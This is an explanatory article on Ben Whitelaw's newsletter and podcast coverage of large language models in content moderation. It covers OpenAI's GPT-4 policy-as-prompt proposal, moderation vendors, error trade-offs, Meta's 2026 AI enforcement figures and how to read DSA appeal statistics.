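# Ben Whitelaw's coverage of large language models and AI in content moderation

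## Who Ben Whitelaw is and how AI moderation works

Ben Whitelaw is a British journalist who covers content moderation, the work of deciding which posts and accounts an online service removes, restricts or leaves up under its rules. He founded and edits the newsletter *Everything in Moderation*, many of whose readers work in moderation. Since March 2024 he has also co-hosted a weekly podcast, *Ctrl-Alt-Speech*, with Mike Masnick, who runs the technology and law blog Techdirt. In both, he has followed the introduction of large language models (LLMs) into moderation. LLMs are AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. His coverage runs from OpenAI's 2023 proposal to moderate content with its model GPT-4 to Meta's 2026 announcement about replacing human reviewers.

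### From comment threads to a newsletter

Whitelaw did moderation work before he began writing about it. According to his FT Strategies profile, he took a degree in English literature at Birmingham and then a master's in newspaper journalism at City University in London. In 2010 he co-founded Wannabe Hacks, a careers site for young journalists, and he later wrote about technology in the public sector for the Guardian's professional networks, according to *Ben Whitelaw*, a WAN-IFRA conference biography. He then spent seven years at The Times and The Sunday Times. *Digital lunch* (2013), a blog post by the UK government department BIS, describes a lunchtime talk he gave while he was Communities Editor of The Times. He was head of audience development when he left in 2018.

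Whitelaw's job included dealing with reader comments, which strained his moderation team after the Brexit vote. He described those months in *The Role of Credibility in Community Management*, an early 2019 episode of Community Signal, a podcast for people who run online communities. A column on Brexit could draw 1,200 comments, many of them 200 or 300 words long, and on some days readers posted 25 to 30 percent more than before. The team had little spare capacity, and he found it hard to persuade senior editors to add people because newsrooms had yet to prove that comments were worth money. Some commenters on both sides went to great lengths to pursue particular opponents. It helped to invite some of the better and more prolific commenters, who might post 20 or more times a day, into the newsroom to meet the politics reporters. That approach works for dozens of people rather than millions.

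By the time of that interview, he had moved to the European Journalism Centre, where he worked on a $1.7 million programme of grants and training for news organisations. He had also started a weekly newsletter, because moderation, which he called an "unsexy idea", had become one of the central arguments about the internet. He told the host, Patrick O'Keefe, that he was undecided on the largest question in that argument, whether technology companies or governments should set the rules.

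He had much firmer views about the people who do the work. Facebook was opening an outsourced office in Sofia, where perhaps 150 workers would take over Turkish content from Dublin. Whitelaw called this a risk because the new reviewers would have to master intricate guidelines while working for another company, far from headquarters. One of the big problems, he said, was "this idea that anybody can do this work". He wondered whether Facebook would rethink its platform if it had to employ its moderators directly, with the wages and training that staff get. This was four years before OpenAI's proposal, so he came to AI moderation already believing that companies underrated the skill in the job, which helps explain his later remarks.

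### Who writes what

The newsletter has a small readership by the standards of consumer media. It had just over 1,900 subscribers in September 2023, and an undated profile on the podcast host Buzzsprout gives a figure of more than 2,200. But its readers include staff at Meta, Google, LinkedIn and ByteDance who work in trust and safety, the industry's name for the teams and suppliers that write and enforce platforms' rules, so Whitelaw is often writing about his own subscribers. Members pay just under $2 a week, and he has told readers that the newsletter would have folded without them. He has run it alongside a consulting job at FT Strategies, where he advises publishers on digital growth.

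*Everything in Moderation* now has several authors. Whitelaw writes Week in Review and Alice Hunsberger writes T&S Insider, according to the conference organiser IQPC. Hunsberger ran trust and safety at the dating apps OkCupid and Grindr. She is now head of trust and safety at Musubi, which sells AI tools to moderation teams, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alice Hunsberger*. Her column therefore gives the view of an experienced practitioner who also works for a vendor, and its opinions can't be attributed to Whitelaw.

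Whitelaw announced a third newsletter, The Regulatory Brief, on 30 November 2026. Owen Bennett, until recently head of international online safety at the UK regulator Ofcom, is to write it every other Wednesday until the end of March, with support from the safety company Resolver. Whitelaw (2026) introduced him in an interview, *Owen Bennett on online safety enforcement in 2026 and what comes next*. Whitelaw has the byline, so a reader could easily credit him with the mark of six out of ten that Bennett gives the first phase of European and British enforcement. Whitelaw gives his own views in the introduction, writing that the rollout of age checks "has left a lot to be desired" and that there are serious questions about how existing regulation will handle the products of the leading AI companies.

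The podcast needs the same care because up to four parties may discuss any given story (Whitelaw, Masnick, a guest and a sponsor), and Masnick in particular often disagrees with his co-host. Masnick introduced the show in Techdirt's *Announcing Ctrl-Alt-Speech* (2024) as a weekly discussion of a few top stories, with expert guests and an emphasis on countries other than the United States. A charitable fund for trust and safety paid part of the launch costs, and each episode was to have a single sponsor who would join for a short discussion. In August 2025 the hosts devoted an episode to what the show would need to become sustainable, and around the hundredth episode they opened a page for listeners' donations.

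### What an edition looks like

Whitelaw usually writes a weekly selection of news with short comments. A typical example is edition 215, *UK safety bill "not technically feasible", ActiveFence acquires rival and familiar faces* (Whitelaw, 2023), published on 8 September 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's proposal. It sorted the week's news into four sections, on policies, products, platforms and people. Each section had one or two items of a paragraph or so, and most ended with a list of links without comments. Whitelaw then included a few social media posts that had caught his eye and the week's job advertisement, for a policy post at OpenAI.

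The lead item was about the UK's Online Safety Bill. A junior minister had seemed to concede that the technology for scanning encrypted messages did not yet exist. Whitelaw reported the Financial Times story, noted that privacy campaigners saw a victory and that others doubted it, and linked to a comparison of the government's statements in July and September. He did not say who was right. He closed with a joke from a Financial Times reader.

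He went a little further on the week's business news. ActiveFence, which sells moderation tools, had bought Spectrum Labs, which made AI models for moderation. After quoting the press release and a TechCrunch reporter, he added one sentence of his own, saying he wouldn't be surprised if more small companies in the field found buyers within 12 to 18 months. That forecast can be checked, but he gave no argument for it. The same edition shows how small the field is. Its appeal for new members quotes praise from a reader called "Justin", and the Buzzsprout profile attributes the same words to Justin Davis, chief executive of Spectrum Labs. Whitelaw's item on the sale does not mention the connection.

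The edition also covers AI as a labour issue. Sama, an outsourcing firm that had moderated content for Meta in Kenya until that March, reportedly planned to hire more than 2,000 people to label images and videos for machine learning. Two former workers had accused the firm of protecting an employee who, they alleged, had raped colleagues. Whitelaw's only comment was that he hoped the standard of care had improved. He wrote more warmly about Richard Mathenge, who had just appeared on TIME's list of influential people in AI. Mathenge had helped train the model behind ChatGPT while at Sama and had then helped form a union for African content moderators.

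Whitelaw's longer writing includes an essay, for a book on the trust and safety industry, that describes three eras of content moderation in the media. He and Masnick built a special episode on it, which Techdirt's *Ctrl-Alt-Speech* page presents as "The (Content Moderation) Eras Tour". But most of the evidence for his views on AI moderation comes from remarks of a sentence or two, made in passing over several years about that week's news. A position assembled from them is likely to have gaps and include some changes of mind.

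### How a service moderates a post

Suppose someone comments under a news video, "Somebody should shut her up for good." This could be a threat or a crude remark about a politician's speeches.

1. **Detection.** Software scans the comment when the user posts it or soon afterwards, or another user reports it. For images and videos, services also check for copies of known illegal material by comparing digital fingerprints.
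2. **Decision.** If the software is confident enough, it acts alone. Otherwise the comment joins a queue for a human reviewer, who decides which rule it breaks, if any, and what follows: removal, a warning screen, reduced reach, a suspended account.
3. **Notice.** The service tells the author what it did and, ideally, under which rule and why.
4. **Appeal.** The author asks the service to look again, and another reviewer or another system checks the decision.

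In the EU, a user who is still unhappy can go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, an independent organisation certified under the Digital Services Act (DSA) to review platforms' decisions. The DSA gives users a right to contest moderation, but the body's rulings do not bind the platform.

Any step can fail. If the comment goes undetected, there is no decision to appeal. If the notice cites only a breach of "community guidelines", the author has little basis for an appeal. When companies talk about AI moderation, they usually mean the first two steps, although software can also write the notice and handle the appeal.

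### Filters, classifiers and language models

Three kinds of software do this work, and they differ most when a rule changes. In one example from Edition 215, the dating app Bumble had rewritten its guidelines to count agreeing to meet someone and never turning up as bullying and abusive conduct. The comparison here uses a hypothetical service, rather than Bumble itself, that has to find such cases in users' messages and complaints.

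A **keyword filter** looks for listed words or phrases. To cover the new rule, somebody adds "stood me up" and "never showed" to the list, which takes minutes. The filter will then catch "the waiter never showed" and miss "I sat in that bar for an hour like an idiot", because it matches strings of letters without considering their meaning in context.

A **classifier** is a model that assigns content to a category, such as "hate speech" or "allowed". Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled, often many thousands, and it learns the statistical patterns that distinguish the categories. It can catch the message about the bar if the training examples included enough like it. But there are no examples yet for the Bumble rule. The service has to collect messages, write instructions for labellers, pay them (the kind of work Sama was hiring for), retrain the model and test it. Old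 labels may also be wrong now, since people marked no-shows as acceptable under the earlier rule. This can take weeks or months, during which the enforced rule differs from the written one.

With an LLM, the service can skip that round of training. It gives the model the written policy and the post and asks it to apply the policy, a method known as policy-as-prompt. The model returns a decision, often with a short explanation. When the rule changes, someone edits the paragraph about no-shows, and the model applies the new wording to the next post.

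This is appealing, but the policy team still needs a set of posts that people have judged by hand, to check whether the model applies the new paragraph as intended. The paragraph may not cover someone who cancelled ten minutes beforehand, or whose train broke down. Human reviewers settle such cases partly through training and by asking each other, and much of what they know never reaches the written policy. A model given only the text has to fill that gap some other way. LLMs also need far more computing per post than a word list, so a large service may run a simpler filter or classifier on every post and send only the doubtful ones to an LLM or a person.

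### Two kinds of error

All these tools make mistakes, and so do people. A false positive is content wrongly acted on, while a false negative is violating content wrongly left up. Over-enforcement is a pattern of many false positives.

A classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for posts that look more like violations, and the service removes every post that scores above a threshold it chooses. In the example below, 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.

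| Service removes posts scoring above | Violations removed | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (lenient) | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 (strict) | 90 | 10 | 200 |

The stricter threshold catches 30 more violations but also removes 180 more innocent posts, six for each extra violation caught. Of the 290 posts it removes, about 69 percent broke no rule. This happens because the scores of innocent and violating posts overlap. A post that quotes a slur to condemn it can score as high as one that uses a disguised slur, so a threshold low enough to catch the second also catches the first. A better model separates the two groups' scores and can reduce both errors at once, which moving the threshold can't do.

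Overall accuracy hides most of this. The strict setting gets 97.9 percent of the 10,000 posts right and the lenient one 99.4 percent, but a tool that removed nothing would score 99 percent, because 99 percent of the posts broke no rules. A single accuracy figure therefore tells customers very little unless the company also reports how common violations were and whether the errors were mostly wrongful removals or missed violations.

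An LLM that answers only "remove" or "allow" has no visible threshold, but the wording of the policy sets the same trade-off. "Remove anything that could be read as a threat" is stricter than "remove only explicit threats." An edit meant to clarify a rule can unintentionally make it stricter or more lenient.

The counts also don't show how much each error matters. O'Keefe made this point to Whitelaw in Community Signal's 2019 interview. He said platforms expect human reviewers to push a button within a second and a half, like "human robots". He guessed that this probably works for 96 to 99 percent of decisions, but that the rest include the cases where somebody dies. The ten false negatives in the strict row might be ten insults, or nine insults and one man announcing that he is about to take a life.

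## Letting a model apply a written policy: OpenAI's proposal and the vendors

On 15 August 2023 OpenAI proposed that online services let GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, apply their written rules to users' posts. The company already used the model this way itself. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure that anyone with access to the model through OpenAI's programming interface could copy:

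1. Policy experts write a rule, choose a small number of example posts and label each one by hand. OpenAI calls these posts the golden set.
2. GPT-4 receives the rule and the same posts, without the experts' answers, and produces its own labels.
3. The experts look at the posts where the labels differ. They ask GPT-4 for the reasoning behind its choice, work out whether the wording of the rule was to blame, and clarify it if so. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they are satisfied.
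4. If the service has too many posts to run GPT-4 on all of them, its engineers can use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model.

Most of the value is in step 3. Suppose a rule bans threats, and GPT-4 flags "I'll kill you if you spoil the finale", which the experts had allowed. The experts meant serious threats but never wrote that down. A new human reviewer might have made the same mistake, and the experts might have heard about it only weeks later, through appeals. But after enough rounds, agreement on the golden set proves little, because the experts have fitted the wording to those posts. They need to test the rule on new posts to find out whether it works.

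Step 4 makes the system somewhat less flexible, because the small model is a classifier and needs retraining whenever the rule changes, though GPT-4 can produce the new labels much faster than people can.

OpenAI claimed that its method cut the cycle of writing a policy, labelling posts and gathering feedback "from months to hours". A service could revise its rules that quickly and still enforce them badly. OpenAI also promised less distress for moderators and more consistent labels, arguing that people interpret long policies differently and take time to absorb changes.

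OpenAI's comparison with human labellers was less favourable to GPT-4 than the headlines were. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI finds GPT-4 can improve online platforms' content moderation efforts* (2023) reported that GPT-4 sometimes did better than people on some tasks. But Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reported that the technique was still less effective than experienced moderators. Both reports can be right, since the result depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. OpenAI warned that training could leave the model with unwanted biases, and that people would have to monitor and check its output. It wanted them to concentrate on the difficult cases.

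### Masnick's doubts

Masnick responded in Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation*, whose full headline adds that the company seems "A Bit Too Trusting". He expected GPT-4 to be useful but had several objections to how OpenAI presented it.

His biggest question was whether the model would be consistent. A language model picks its words by probability, so it can give different answers to the same question, and users already complain that moderators treat similar cases differently. He also doubted that the model could recognise bad faith. Some users disguise abuse as innocent posts and then protest that they have been singled out, and he saw little or no sign that AI could detect this. Explanations were another concern, because the DSA would soon oblige platforms to give reasons for most of their decisions, and nobody can be sure that the reason GPT-4 readily supplies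 is the real one.

Masnick also reported praise from Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer. Alex Stamos, who directed the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that his students had tested GPT-4 against their own models and Google's Perspective, and that GPT-4 often did better with little work on the prompt. Dave Willner, who until recently had run trust and safety at OpenAI, thought GPT-4 was probably less accurate than he was but competitive with the median working moderator in at least some categories. (Willner is also named in the acknowledgements of OpenAI's post, so he was not an independent observer.) Masnick worried that companies buying the technology might ignore the caveats both men had attached. Stanford Law School's *MC Weekly Update 9/6*, the notes to a podcast by Stamos and the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, made the related point that only people who read the whole post would see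 that OpenAI was describing an experiment, meant to improve policies and then assist human experts.

None of this can be attributed to Whitelaw. His edition 215, published three weeks after the proposal, has no item about it. He mentioned OpenAI there only in passing and gave no hint of whether he shared his future co-host's doubts.

The objection about consistency is partly out of date, because engineers can reduce the randomness by having a model always choose its most probable answer. But a model that gives the same answer every time to one wording may change its answer when somebody rephrases the rule without changing its meaning. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), by Palla and colleagues, examines this and the method's other technical, organisational and regulatory problems. Vendors have since tried to build tools that depend less on exact phrasing.

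### What the newer tools changed

Willner became one of those vendors when he and Samidh Chakrabarti, formerly head of civic integrity at Meta, founded Zentropi, which makes a smaller model tuned for moderation. The two had earlier published advice on writing rules for general-purpose models in Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*. In the talk covered by Tech Policy Press' *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*, he warned against treating such models as a panacea and recommended giving the model the full policy again with every post, to keep it close to the text. He also argued for smaller models tuned for moderation.

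To train CoPE, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) wrote sets of policies that contradict each other, from very permissive to very strict, and labelled the same posts under each. A comment might count as hate speech under one policy and be acceptable under another. A model that has only learned what hate speech usually looks like will get one of the two labels wrong, so it has to use the policy text to get both right.

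This only works if the policies are clear. To test that, the team asked another AI model to reword each policy without changing its meaning, then had a GPT-4-based tool label posts under both versions. People reviewed only the posts that received different labels, and tightened the wording. This is close to OpenAI's step 3, but it uses a second wording instead of experts' answers to find problems.

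The finished model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters, about 1 percent of the size of the largest models by the team's estimate. It answers only 0 or 1, in less than a fifth of a second. On the team's own hate speech test it scored 91 percent, against 87 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The score, called F1, combines the share of flagged posts that broke the rule with the share of violations caught. On a public hate speech test the two models tied at 84. On harassment, CoPE scored only 73 percent, and about three in ten of the posts it flagged broke no rule. GPT-4o did far worse, missing 83 percent of the violations. All the tests were in English, and most used the developers' own data and policies, so they are weak evidence of how CoPE would perform on a service with vaguer rules or users who write in another language.

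In October 2025, OpenAI took a different approach with a larger, slower model that writes out its reasoning before it decides. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two versions that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Both use policy-as-prompt, so a gaming forum could screen for talk of cheating and a review site for fake reviews. In 2023, OpenAI had expected services to turn their finished policies into classifiers, but with these models they could supply the policy itself for every decision.

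OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform the new model, and that running the model on all content takes a lot of time and computing. The company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal version should examine. Even so, this kind of safety reasoning used up to 16 percent of total computing in some recent launches. A trained classifier may therefore remain the better choice for a service with a stable rule and plenty of labelled examples.

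Clavata.ai tries to avoid ambiguity by not writing policies in ordinary prose. Its founder, Brett Levenson, worked on moderation at Meta, where policy staff wrote a rule, operations staff turned it into training for reviewers, and the reviewers' labels eventually reached him. Those labels often didn't match what the policy staff had meant. In Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *A Tale of Two Internets*, he described his alternative, "policy as code". The policy writer breaks a rule into a tree of small questions, tests it on examples and, when a verdict looks wrong, finds the branch responsible. The software can work on several questions at once and stop as soon as it finds a violation. A special operator can limit a rule to a given context.

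Levenson's example was a ban on pornography with an exception for art. Somebody has to define art, and no definition will please everyone. He said he would accept less agreement on the definition in return for consistent and transparent decisions. That's a reasonable trade, but the customer should know about it, because a tool can consistently apply a bad definition of art.

### One rule and three photographs

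Facebook had to define art too, long before it had language models. Willner, who wrote many of its first rules, told the story in Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Moderating is Such Sweet Sorrow*, an episode from 1 October 2025 that he recorded with Masnick while Whitelaw was away. The original rule was to remove anything that looked like a naked person. That covered the many holiday photos of Michelangelo's *David*, so Facebook declared that rocks are not people and therefore can't be naked.

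Here is how the two wordings, lightly paraphrased, would treat three pictures:

| Picture | "Remove anything that looks like a naked person" | With the addition "Things made of stone, paint, wood or metal are not people" |
|---|---|---|
| A tourist's photo of *David* | Remove | Allow |
| An art photograph of a nude model | Remove | Remove |
| The Vietnam War photo of a naked girl fleeing napalm | Remove | Remove |

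Adding one sentence to the policy reverses the decision on *David*. It also means that no photograph counts as art, and Facebook became notorious for taking down the Pulitzer Prize-winning napalm photograph. Masnick said this seemed bad. Willner called it a trade-off, because the alternative was to teach 10,000 reviewers to share a view of what art is.

With a model that can process images, nobody has to retrain the 10,000. The policy author adds the sentence, runs the pictures again and has the new verdicts in minutes. She might then try "Allow photographs of recognised historical importance." That would keep the napalm picture up, if the model recognises it, but it would not protect a picture taken in a war this morning, which has not had time to gain recognition. As Willner said, anyone who knew the napalm photo only from a description would want it removed. The reason for keeping it is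 not visible in the picture, and Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately trained CoPE without rules that need outside information or a judgement of the author's intentions.

### Can moderation at scale be done well?

Willner was on the podcast because he had just built a conference speech around Masnick's best-known argument. In Techdirt's *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2019), Masnick proposed that content moderation at scale is impossible to do well. He borrowed the form of the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system is perfectly fair, but offered his own theorem as a maxim, not a mathematical proof. He was objecting to politicians and journalists who expected a standard nobody could meet. Daring Fireball's *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2023) quotes his explanation that he was not telling companies to give up or denying that they could improve.

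Willner summarised the argument as three reasons. People hate being moderated because they thought they should post what they posted. Moderators are bad at working out what to remove. At a large enough scale, even a tiny error rate looks like incompetence, because a service that gets 99.9 percent of a billion decisions right still makes a million mistakes.

He told Masnick that all this was true of every system so far, but he argues that much of the failure came from the tools, which have since changed. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports that Willner compared the old way of developing policy to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel", because the effects of a change took months to appear. Now a policy writer can test a rule before it harms anyone. Zentropi's product also compares the writer's own decisions with the written rule and flags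 where they differ. So moderators should get better at deciding what to remove. Users might resent the decisions less if a model explained them, or if they could choose their own settings or join a community with rules they like. And if many communities make the decisions, no single company is responsible for all the mistakes.

Masnick thought it was a good speech and agreed that the new tools could bring a significant improvement. He and Willner disagree less than the framing suggests. Willner expects nothing close to perfection, so he concedes that moderation can't be done "well" if that means without constant, visible error. Masnick never denied that it could be done much better than it is today.

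It is less certain that the improvement will arrive, and Willner himself gave some of the best reasons for doubt. He said it was impossible to turn matters of taste into a manual for "a big factory to make decisions". He and Masnick had been discussing Meta's rules for romantic role play with chatbots, and he saw no social consensus on where the line should be. Even if a model applies one side's rule faithfully, the other side will be just as angry. Speaking about countries imposing their own internet laws, he also said that moderation gets harder very quickly as the number of rule sets grows. That is in some tension with his hopes for decentralisation, although a community that enforces only its own rules has an easier job than a company enforcing fifty countries' laws.

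Masnick's remarks to Levenson three weeks later are more helpful to the vendors. He said people rarely object to a platform's policy and almost always object to how the platform applied it. If he's right, more consistent enforcement would deal with a large share of complaints. But many people who say a platform misapplied its rule are arguing about what the rule should mean, and a model that follows the written rule more closely won't settle that disagreement.

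Research from the conference where Willner spoke gives mixed support for this approach. Bernard reports that Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues tested whether language models can distinguish hateful speech from posts that quote it in order to argue against it. The models, including the latest commercial ones, typically failed in at least 15 to 20 percent of cases. Asking them to reason step by step substantially reduced the wrongful flags, so the problem looks treatable, though the fix requires more computing per post. Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School found that people trust a language model less than a human to judge their posts. They responded better when the model explained a decision and helped them understand the rules. These findings support Willner's hopes for explanations but count against letting models make the decisions.

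Willner listed open questions of his own, including how well the models work across languages and cultures, and how to cope with the complicated rulebooks the models make possible. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, published in *Big Data & Society*, argues that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, it is not clear that they should.

### How Whitelaw treats vendors, and who pays

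Whitelaw usually attributes companies' claims to them without testing them. In his item on ActiveFence's purchase of Spectrum Labs, he quoted the press release's description of the deal as "the largest M&A within the Trust & Safety industry". He added that he wouldn't be surprised to see more such sales within 12 to 18 months, a period that ended by March 2025 at the latest. He named no firms and gave no number, so a couple of minor sales would bear him out, and even a complete absence of sales would hardly refute him. Without a count of the sales in that period, the forecast is no evidence for or against his judgement. Small firms were also entering the field, including Zentropi.

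Two years later, in the October 2025 episode that featured Levenson, Whitelaw discussed the compulsory face checks Tinder had introduced and said you never want to believe a platform's press release about a safety feature without thinking critically. He then repeated the company's figures, a 60 percent fall in users' exposure to bad actors and a 40 percent fall in reports of them, and called them "very chunky". He mentioned that they came from a weighted sample but didn't ask how Tinder had identified the bad actors it counted, which listeners would need to know to judge the figures.

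Near the start of the same episode, Whitelaw told listeners that Clavata's platform lets customers go "from defining a policy to enforcement in minutes". The line, which resembles OpenAI's "months to hours", was an advertisement. Clavata had sponsored the episode, and Masnick's interview with Levenson was the sponsor's segment. Whitelaw has also done sponsored interviews himself. In Techdirt's *Modulate CEO Mike Pappas On Voice Moderation*, he talks to the head of the podcast's launch sponsor, which sells software for moderating speech in voice chat. Techdirt's *Is This The Real Life?* lists Concentrix, which sells trust and safety services, as a sponsor of an episode he presented with a guest host.

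The podcast labels these arrangements, and they don't show that sponsors influence what either host says about the news. But some of the companies Whitelaw covers help pay for the coverage, and a claim he makes on the podcast may be the sponsor's own copy. The paid interviews are useful for learning how a product is supposed to work, but they are a poor way to find out whether it does. Masnick rightly asked Levenson how his system handles context, and got a detailed answer about its design. He didn't ask how often it makes mistakes, and Levenson didn't give a figure.

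## How accurate AI moderation is, and in which languages

Meta published some error figures for its own AI moderation in March 2026. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would hand more of the enforcement on its apps to "more advanced AI systems". It also launched an AI assistant that helps users with account problems and explains why the company took down their posts. It reported these results from early tests:

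- The systems caught twice as much rule-breaking sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with a rate of mistakes more than 60 percent lower.
- They stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day, aimed at users' login details, that no review team had caught.
- User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80 percent.
- Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7 percent.
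- The systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online. Meta had previously covered around 80 languages.

The first result is the most informative because it shows improvement on both kinds of error, which a stricter threshold alone could not have achieved. But Meta didn't say how much of the solicitation its reviewers had been catching before. If it was 5 percent, catching twice as much would still leave 90 percent of it up. The scam figure has the same problem, since nobody outside the company knows how many attempts got through.

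According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers. It deploys a system only after seeing it consistently do better than current methods. Every model must also meet "specific accuracy benchmarks", which Meta does not state.

### Whitelaw's argument

Whitelaw responded the following week in *For Meta or Worse*, the Ctrl-Alt-Speech episode of 26 March 2026, which has probably his fullest statement on AI moderation. He joked that Meta was waving "a kind of magic wand", but also said he was trying to be open-minded. His argument runs roughly like this:

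1. Human moderators have had to look at terrible material for years, and AI could spare them much of it.
2. AI could make enforcement more consistent. He mentioned some interesting start-ups and research from the Stanford conference that Masnick had attended.
3. Some of the gains Meta announced, such as the one on sexual solicitation, were probably possible before the recent AI boom.
4. The language claim is hard to believe, because in some countries Meta has had no moderation system that understands the language and culture.
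5. Platforms already use AI in moderation, and many of the decisions they make now are wrong.

Whitelaw concluded that it was "really up for grabs" whether the systems would be as effective as Meta claimed. He also passed on a widespread suspicion that Meta mainly wanted to save money on reviewers and suppliers.

He gave no evidence for the third point, though Meta's figures don't rule it out. For solicitation, Meta compared its new systems with human reviewers, and an older classifier might also have beaten the reviewers. For celebrity impersonation, Meta did make the comparison he wanted. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) mention a test in which LLMs outperformed both its existing automation and its human review.

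Later data also suggest that some of the gains are new. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year reports prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in two quarters, and Meta credits LLMs. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16 to 0.20–0.21 percent over the same period, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Part of the fall in nudity could also come from a change in how Meta measures prevalence. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published that March, the company wrote that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this.

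### The MetaMind test

Whitelaw tried to check the language claim by asking Meta's chatbot in WhatsApp which languages and niche subcultures the new systems would cover that the old ones had not. The chatbot returned passages from the announcement, along with a claim that MetaMind, described as an AI system for specific industries and professions, would help improve moderation. When he asked for more, he got a link to a blog post by Meta House, a company unrelated to Meta. He pointed this out, and the chatbot's next reply withdrew the claim.

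Masnick loved the story but thought it was poor evidence about moderation. He said chatbots have no accurate information about themselves and just generate replies that keep a conversation going and sound legitimate. A model that compares a post with a policy has a much narrower task. He expected the technology to be far better at that, and probably better than people at a lot of it. He also mentioned Willner's case for optimism. Whitelaw admitted that he had used the example "slightly facetiously".

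Masnick is right about enforcement, since Whitelaw had asked about a company's plans, and the chatbot had little information on those beyond a press release. Whitelaw's test is more relevant to the other half of the announcement, because Meta's new assistant is supposed to tell users why their posts were removed and how they can appeal. An invented answer there could lead someone to appeal on the wrong grounds. But Whitelaw may have tested the wrong product, since he used the general chatbot in WhatsApp, and Meta launched the assistant in the Facebook and Instagram apps and their Help Center.

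### Are 85 percent of decisions wrong?

For his fifth point, Whitelaw cited the 2025 figures that User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, had just published. He asked Masnick whether he had expected that "as many as 85% of moderation decisions might be incorrect". Masnick objected that the figure covered only decisions that people had taken to User Rights, and that people are more likely to appeal if the platform has wronged them. Whitelaw said that was fair. He then gave the underlying numbers, about 3,000 incorrect decisions in around 3,600 proceedings, and said that a very small proportion of incorrect decisions would have given him more confidence in Meta's plans.

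Masnick's objection can account for the whole figure. Suppose platforms make 1,000,000 decisions and get 1 percent of them wrong. That makes 10,000 wrong decisions and 990,000 right ones. If users appeal 5 percent of the wrong decisions, there are 500 good appeals. If they appeal only 0.01 percent of the right ones, there are another 99. So 500 of the 599 appeals succeed, about 83 percent, even though the platforms got 99 percent of their decisions right. Far worse platforms could produce the same success rate:

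| Decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions appealed | Right decisions appealed | Good appeals | Bad appeals | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.01% | 500 | 99 | 83% |
| 9% | 5% | 0.1% | 4,500 | 910 | 83% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% | 25,000 | 5,000 | 83% |

Readers can't tell from the last column which of these platforms they are dealing with, but the column does put an upper limit on the error rate. As long as users appeal wrong decisions at least as readily as right ones, the share of all decisions that are wrong can't exceed the share of appeals that succeed. If only 5 percent of appeals had succeeded, at most 5 percent of decisions would have been wrong. Whitelaw was therefore right that a small proportion of successful appeals would have been reassuring, but he was mistaken to treat the large one as bad news, because it is compatible with almost any error rate.

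Other European figures also depend on which cases are counted. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems under the DSA. Outside dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025. Going to an outside body takes more effort, so the people who do it may have stronger cases on average.

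How User Rights counts unanswered cases also matters. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives the exact figure as 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells software and advice to moderation teams.) In cases with a substantive legal review, User Rights disagreed with the platform 72.1 percent of the time, but many cases had no such review. Where User Rights expected a platform to supply the post it had restricted, it decided 66 percent of cases on the basis of missing information, nearly all of them in the user's favour. This rule is sensible, since otherwise a platform could win by not replying, but a decision made this way isn't evidence that the platform misjudged the post.

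In 35.8 percent of completed cases, the platform reversed its own decision early in the process. Many of those decisions were presumably real mistakes, but a platform that has to pay for the proceedings might also reverse a decision to save trouble.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that defaults matter even more at this larger body, which also handles disputes about YouTube and Threads. Eder and colleagues count more than 7,000 default decisions, which the body issued because it could not review the content. It found for the user in 59 percent of the roughly 3,000 cases it could review. Counting the defaults as platform errors would raise that figure to about 88 percent.

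Eder and colleagues present the User Rights results as a reason for outside checks on automated moderation, but they do not separate AI decisions from human ones. According to User Rights' *Article 21 of the DSA in Practice*, the cases came from TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, LinkedIn and Pinterest, so the results are not about Meta alone. Whitelaw can use them to argue that platforms got many decisions wrong and failed to fix them until an outsider stepped in, but not that AI will make more mistakes than the reviewers it replaces.

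### Meta's own error rate

Meta's figures for precision, the share of its removals that were correct, are a better guide to the overall rate. Meta estimates precision by having people relabel samples of the content it has acted on. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was around 91 and 92 percent, respectively. So about 8 or 9 of every 100 removals were wrong, which is close to the middle row of the table.

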